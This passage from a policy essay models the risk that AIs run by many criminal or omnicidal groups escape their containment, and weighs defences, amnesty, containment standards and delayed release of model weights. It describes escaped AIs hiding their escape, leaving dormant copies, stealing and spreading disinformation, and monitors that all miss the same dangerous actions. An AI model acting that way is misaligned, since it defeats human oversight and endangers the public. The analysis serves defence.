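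The same figures can also be worrying, as rosehadshar acknowledges, because there are so many people in the world. If one attack in 10,000 came from somebody who wanted everyone dead, there would be about one such attack a year. Nobody knows the actual fraction. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has pointed out that some people who want to kill everyone, or think it would be right, may have kept quiet about it. Counts based on manifestos and arrests would miss them.

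AI could also weaken the argument about groups. Suppose someone needs four helpers, and one in 10,000 of the people they could approach would agree. They would have to ask about 40,000 people, any of whom might call the police. If an AI could do the helpers' work, the person wouldn't have to ask anyone. The AI might refuse or report them, though retraining it could make that less likely. Torres suspects that individuals with private grievances are the most numerous potential world destroyers. The need for helpers has held these individuals back most.

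The argument about competence is even weaker for containment. Aum failed with biological weapons because it lacked the skill to make them work. A group would also need skill to keep a capable AI under control, but not to let it escape. If an escaped AI were likely to kill everyone, an incompetent omnicidal group would be nearly as dangerous as a competent one, provided it could obtain such an AI.

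That last condition is the best reason for doubt. An AI able to kill everyone might need more computing power than a lone fanatic can pay for, or developers might stop publishing models before they become that capable. Simple ways to kill dozens of strangers have also been available for decades, and almost nobody has used them.

Kallenborn and Ackerman were probably right in 2023 that the immediate danger was negligible, since no AI at the time could have done what such groups wanted. Their estimate depends on that ability staying scarce, and they expect the risk to rise once somebody invents a superhuman AI and knowledge of how to reproduce it spreads. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people want everyone dead, but that number will matter much more if capable models become easy to download, particularly as one careless group may be enough to cause mass death.

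## What happens when many groups each decide for themselves?

A 5% risk of escape may be a sensible gamble for one gang, but everyone else is exposed to every gang's gamble at once. Suppose n groups each run an AI with a residual risk of p, and their failures are independent of each other. Each group keeps control with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one AI escapes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

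| Groups | If each accepts a 1% risk | If each accepts a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

To bring the overall risk from 100 groups down to 10%, each group would have to accept a risk of no more than about 0.1%. In the spending model, that would cost each group $6.2 million instead of $2.3 million. A group would pay that willingly only if it had around $950 million at stake, and few criminal groups have that much to lose. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of actors will eventually be able to train a powerful AI, even a 0.1% risk from each would make an escape almost certain.

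The least careful groups contribute most to the overall risk of an escape. If nine groups each run a 1% risk of their AI escaping and a tenth runs a 50% risk, the chance of at least one escape is 54%. Halving the risk at all nine careful groups would cost about $6.2 million in total and lower the overall risk only to 52%. Spending $2.3 million to cut the careless group's risk to 5% would lower the overall risk to 13%.

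### The lowest dyke on the island

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the name "weakest-link" to goods that depend on whoever contributes least. Brooks retells his example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The people of Anarchia, a low-lying island, each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so the height of that dyke determines how well they are all protected.

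An islander who would like a three-metre dyke has no reason to build one if a neighbour stops at one metre. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyses the same problem in computer systems that several people have to keep secure. He finds that reliability depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Reliability also tends to fall as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds taking care very burdensome.

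Hirshleifer's theory gives some reason for hope. On his island, a neighbour's high dyke doesn't protect people who neglect their own, so they are less tempted to leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who chose in turn, and the results strongly supported it. But Varian's analysis of choices made in turn assumes that each player can see what the previous one did, and gangs hide what they do from each other. An omnicidal group may even want containment to fail.

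Gangs are also worse off than the islanders. Ten dykes of equal height protect the island as well as one dyke of that height would, but if ten gangs each accept a 5% risk, the combined risk is about 40%.

When many groups each decide for themselves, even a selfish gang can have less reason to take care. Suppose an escape by any gang's AI would cost every gang its whole $20 million. A gang's own precautions then help it only if nobody else's AI escapes. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that another gang's will, its effective stake is only $10 million, so it accepts a 10% risk of its own AI escaping instead of 5%. The other gangs reason the same way. Seven identical gangs can settle at a risk of about 8.5% each, or 46% overall. Eight can't settle at any level of care, because each gang's cuts make precautions less worthwhile for the rest, until none of them spends anything and an escape is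 more than 99% likely.

Real gangs would not change their behaviour so abruptly when their number reached eight. They don't know how many others there are, and the escape of another gang's AI might do them little harm. Still, the familiar excuse that "somebody else will do it anyway" is a correct calculation in this example.

### When groups share the same flaws

The formula holds only if groups fail independently, but many of them may download the same model and the same software for restricting it. If 100 groups each had a 5% risk, all from one shared flaw, the chance of at least one escape would be 5% instead of 99%, but if one AI escaped, all 100 would. The average number of escapes is five in both cases.

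A mixture of shared and independent failures is more likely. If half of each group's risk came from the shared flaw, the chance of at least one escape would still be about 93%, and the chance of a hundred at once would be 2.5%. Whether this is better than fully independent failures depends on how many escapes the world can handle. If a single escape is enough for a catastrophe, shared failures are better because more years would pass with no escapes. If the authorities can handle five escapes but not a hundred, shared flaws are more dangerous.

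Shared flaws also limit the value of extra checks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that adding more copies can't reduce the failure rate of a set of similar AI monitors below a certain minimum. If every copy overlooks the same 5% of dangerous actions, a thousand copies will overlook them too. The paper recommends using monitors built on different underlying systems, but a gang that checks its AI with another copy of the same model lacks that diversity.

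### Does one escape have to be a catastrophe?

Brooks objects to the island story. A worried islander can build a dyke all the way round their own land, including the border with the careless neighbour. In Brooks's example, walling three sides instead of two costs half as much again, but the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters. Similarly, a hospital or a country could protect itself against other people's escaped AIs. This would work against an AI that steals money or disrupts computers, but probably not against one that can kill everyone.

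Suppose 100 groups each have a 5% risk of escape, and one escape in ten leads to catastrophe. The formula gives a 39% chance of a catastrophe. If better defences cut the proportion of escapes that lead to catastrophe to one in a hundred, that chance falls to 5%. Cutting every group's escape risk to 0.5% would have the same effect, but defences work without anyone having to find the groups or persuade them to take more care.

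If an AI escapes from a gang, someone else may still be able to stop it. For example, a company that rents out servers could switch off the ones the AI is using. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) addresses the worse cases, in which an AI is outside everyone's control. He separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and notes that even the latter would not always end in extinction or catastrophe.

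For the costly cases, he proposes responses that escalate with the danger. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Stronger ones include shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. At the extreme, governments would cut off electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. They would then have to remove the AI before restoring service, because it might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, examines three options with worldwide reach: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. An escape could therefore be survivable but still among the most expensive events in history.

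The authorities might also waste time working out what had happened. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. If the AI had escaped from a hidden gang, investigators might suspect a hostile government first, and the gang would have little reason to correct them.

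### Could well-behaved AIs stop an escaped one?

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that the defence many people expect, in which law-abiding companies and governments use their own AIs to stop an escaped one, would fail in many scenarios, even if the defending AIs were powerful. Attack may be easier than defence in some areas. People may not trust a defending AI enough to give it the access it needs, and it may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international cooperation or a more resilient society would be enough.

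Another of his essays, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, adds that an escaped AI could steal, lie, spread disinformation and start wars or blackouts. A defending AI that obeys its owners and the law could do none of this. It would also have to wait while people with different beliefs and goals agreed on what to do. For instance, it might know that the escaped AI had copied itself to a company's server abroad but still need permission to touch that server. And if nobody had yet learned to control powerful AIs, there might be no trustworthy ones to call on.

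Byrnes thinks only extreme measures might work, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI, or relying on a friendly AI that people could no longer correct. He considers it unlikely that anyone will carry them out successfully.

The best-known reply comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes in *Foom & Doom 1*. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" an unaligned one would need to grow, meaning unexploited opportunities such as poorly secured computers, profitable trades nobody has made and people who are easy to manipulate. If other AIs have already secured the computers and made the trades, an escaped AI has fewer ways to gain power. It would also have to compete for money and chips against AIs that started earlier and have more of both.

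Byrnes answers that the amount of free energy depends on how capable the AI looking for it is. A world with no easy opportunities left for a moderately clever AI could still have many for a superintelligent one. He expects AI to go from the first level to the second in two years at most, so the defenders' years of preparation with weaker AIs wouldn't help much.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies to a scenario in which AI rapidly transforms the economy and then kills humanity. He questions the idea that the rest of the world would make no progress in the meantime. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Buterin is right to expect progress to help defenders as well as attackers. But somebody has to pay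 for the filters and give the second-strongest AI permission to install them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet point out that governments have long been reluctant to spend money on threats that may never arrive.

Which argument is stronger depends largely on how the gang got its AI. If it retrained an open-weight model, companies would probably have had models at least as capable for months, and far more computing power to run them. Christiano's argument then looks fairly strong. If the gang trained a new kind of AI that had just overtaken everyone else's, there might be no stronger AI to defend against it, and Byrnes's argument looks stronger.

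Defenders with better AIs would still have to use them well. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds in its model of finance that AI helps to detect and repair ordinary, reversible damage but does little against sudden, irreversible failures. Those have to be prevented in advance, for example by removing weaknesses and setting hard limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a tool for finding software flaws can also help attackers exploit them, so some defensive AI could make matters worse.

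Gruetzemacher prefers safeguards that don't require anyone to outsmart a superintelligence, such as physical switches that cut power to energy infrastructure, or robots that refuse any command without a cryptographic signature. He thinks these might even discourage an AI from attempting a takeover by making it less sure of success. Generous and colleagues are more doubtful about deterrence, since a rogue AI might have motives that no threat could influence.

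### Publishing evidence that escapes harm operators

If defences are uncertain, it is worth trying to make the groups more careful, most simply by telling them the truth about the danger. Suppose ten gangs each have $20 million at stake. Nine judge their AI correctly and accept a 5% risk of escape, while the tenth thinks its AI is nearly harmless and runs a 50% risk. The chance that at least one AI escapes is 68%. Convincing the tenth gang of the danger would cut that to 40%, and nobody would have to find the gang first, because the warning could reach it through the news.

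However, the gang has to believe what it reads, and criminals have reason to suspect that a government warning about dangerous AI is meant to keep them from using it. A demonstration they could repeat would be more convincing. For example, researchers could publish a harmless simulation in which a popular open-weight model, retrained in a common way, empties its operator's account.

Honest evidence about escapes might also weaken some groups' reasons to contain their AI. In the incidents that Anthropic has reported, its models intruded on other people's systems rather than harming the company directly. A gang could conclude that an escape would mostly harm others. Evidence that an escaped AI could kill everyone might frighten a fraud ring but attract an omnicidal group. Publishing the evidence still seems worthwhile, because there are far more fraud rings than omnicidal groups, and a determined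 omnicidal group would probably suspect the danger already.

### Giving away containment tools

Free tools could help groups that understand the danger but find precautions too expensive. Suppose a tool makes every dollar spent on containment twice as effective, so that k rises from 1 to 2. The gang with $20 million at stake then accepts a 2.5% risk instead of 5%, and spends $1.5 million instead of $2.3 million. The stake below which a group spends nothing falls from $2 million to $1 million. A tool could even help people who give containment no thought, if the developers of popular agent software switched it on by default.

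One objection is that safer tools make criminals more effective. A program that checked an agent's work might have caught JADEPUFFER's missing encryption key. Cheaper containment also attracts newcomers. In the example, containment and expected losses together cost the gang $3.3 million without the tool and $2 million with it. A gang that expected to earn $3 million from its AI would therefore use the AI only if it had the tool.

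How serious this is depends on how much damage an escape would do. Suppose each gang's AI commits $30 million of ordinary crime, and an escape would cost the public $10 billion. Halving the risk of escape from 5% to 2.5% saves the public an average of $250 million per existing gang, while each new gang costs it $280 million. The tool therefore does more good than harm unless it attracts about nine new gangs for every ten existing ones. If an escape would cost only $100 million, the tool saves $2.5 million per existing gang, so helping each gang steal another $3 million would make it do more harm than good.

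The objection is therefore strong for today's agents and much weaker for an AI that could do enormous damage. It also applies more to a checker that corrects an agent's mistakes, which is useful for crime, than to a limit on how many copies an AI can make of itself, which mostly isn't. Keeping these tools secret would make many law-abiding users less safe, because they need all of them too. But a single popular tool would give everyone the same flaws, which is a good reason to publish several that work differently.

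### Rewarding containment after arrest

Lessing's work on drug traffickers suggests that punishment restrains groups only when it depends on how they behave. Varian reaches a related conclusion about weakest-link systems, where making people pay for any failure doesn't generally produce the right amount of care, partly because those who expect full compensation stop being careful. He recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. If everyone else meets the standard, each person does best by meeting it too.

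A rule of this kind could have a large effect on a gang. Suppose a published standard of containment costs $4 million to meet and leaves a 0.9% risk of escape. A gang with $20 million at stake would otherwise choose to spend $2.3 million on containment, so meeting the standard would leave it about $0.9 million worse off. If the gang has a 50% chance of arrest, it will meet the standard in return for a reduction in sentences that its members value at just over $1.8 million. The authorities would have to raise the gang's stake to about $109 million to get the same care by punishing only escapes.

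With a 10% chance of arrest, the reduction would have to be worth nearly $9 million. Even then, a gang could buy whatever precautions look good in court.

Someone would also have to write the standard. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control already appears in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that policymakers don't agree on what the term means in practice. Without an agreed meaning, a judge would find it hard to decide whether a fraud ring had properly guarded against loss of control.

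### Amnesty for reporting an escape

Leniency for reporting an escape slightly weakens a gang's reason to be careful, but it is more worthwhile when there are many groups. If a hundred gangs use the same model with the same flaw, a report from the first to lose control could warn the other 99. A government like the one in RAND's exercise would also learn from a confession that it wasn't under attack from another country.

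An amnesty could cover individual members as well as whole gangs. If each of twenty members has an independent 5% chance of reporting an AI's escape, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. This is the same arithmetic that makes a large number of gangs dangerous, though here it helps. But members who fear each other may all keep quiet, especially in a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which murdered a follower who tried to leave.

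The gang has to notice the escape in time, and a capable AI would try to hide it. The authorities would also receive false reports from pranksters and from criminals hoping for lighter sentences. An amnesty that required the gang to hand over its logs and its copy of the AI would discourage many false reports and help investigators look for the AI's other copies.

### Keeping capable AI away from such groups

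All of these incentives depend on the group having something to lose. Suppose they lead 99 groups to limit their risk of an AI escape to 0.1% each, for a combined risk of 9%. If one more group is omnicidal and runs a 50% risk, the overall chance of an escape rises to 55%. Preventing that group from getting capable AI would work whatever its motives.

Prevention can also achieve a lot among ordinary criminals. If each group has a 5% risk of an escape, reducing the number of groups from 100 to ten cuts the chance of at least one escape from 99% to 40%. To get the same result through incentives, all 100 groups would have to cut their risk to about 0.5%, and in the spending model each would need about ten times as much at stake to do so.

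But the effect of prevention depends on which groups it stops. A ban that relies on fear of the law would mostly deter people with a lot to lose, who are also likely to be the most careful. If it removed the nine groups with a 1% risk each and left the one with a 50% risk, the overall chance of an escape would fall only from 54% to 50%. If capable AI needs expensive hardware, the cost would instead exclude poor groups, many of which would have spent nothing on containment.

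Generous and colleagues write that preventing access to what AI can offer "seems impossible at the moment". Safeguards on models are fragile, and the United States can't control what other countries release. Even if every government banned the publication of weights, somebody might leak a model. Enforcing a ban on possession could require intrusive surveillance of ordinary people's computers. And if Byrnes is right about cheap training, groups may eventually be able to train their own models.

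Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds, and found limited optimism about them. The specialists answered in early 2025, before criminals had run a ransomware attack with an AI agent, and some might now see more reason to try such measures.

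A delay is easier to achieve than a permanent ban. If developers waited an extra year before publishing the weights of their most capable models, groups that rely on downloads would be roughly 15 to 22 months behind the leading public models instead of three to ten. Defenders would have another year to find and repair weaknesses, and researchers could learn how each model tends to get round its restrictions before any gang had a copy. However, the many legitimate users of open models would also have to wait.
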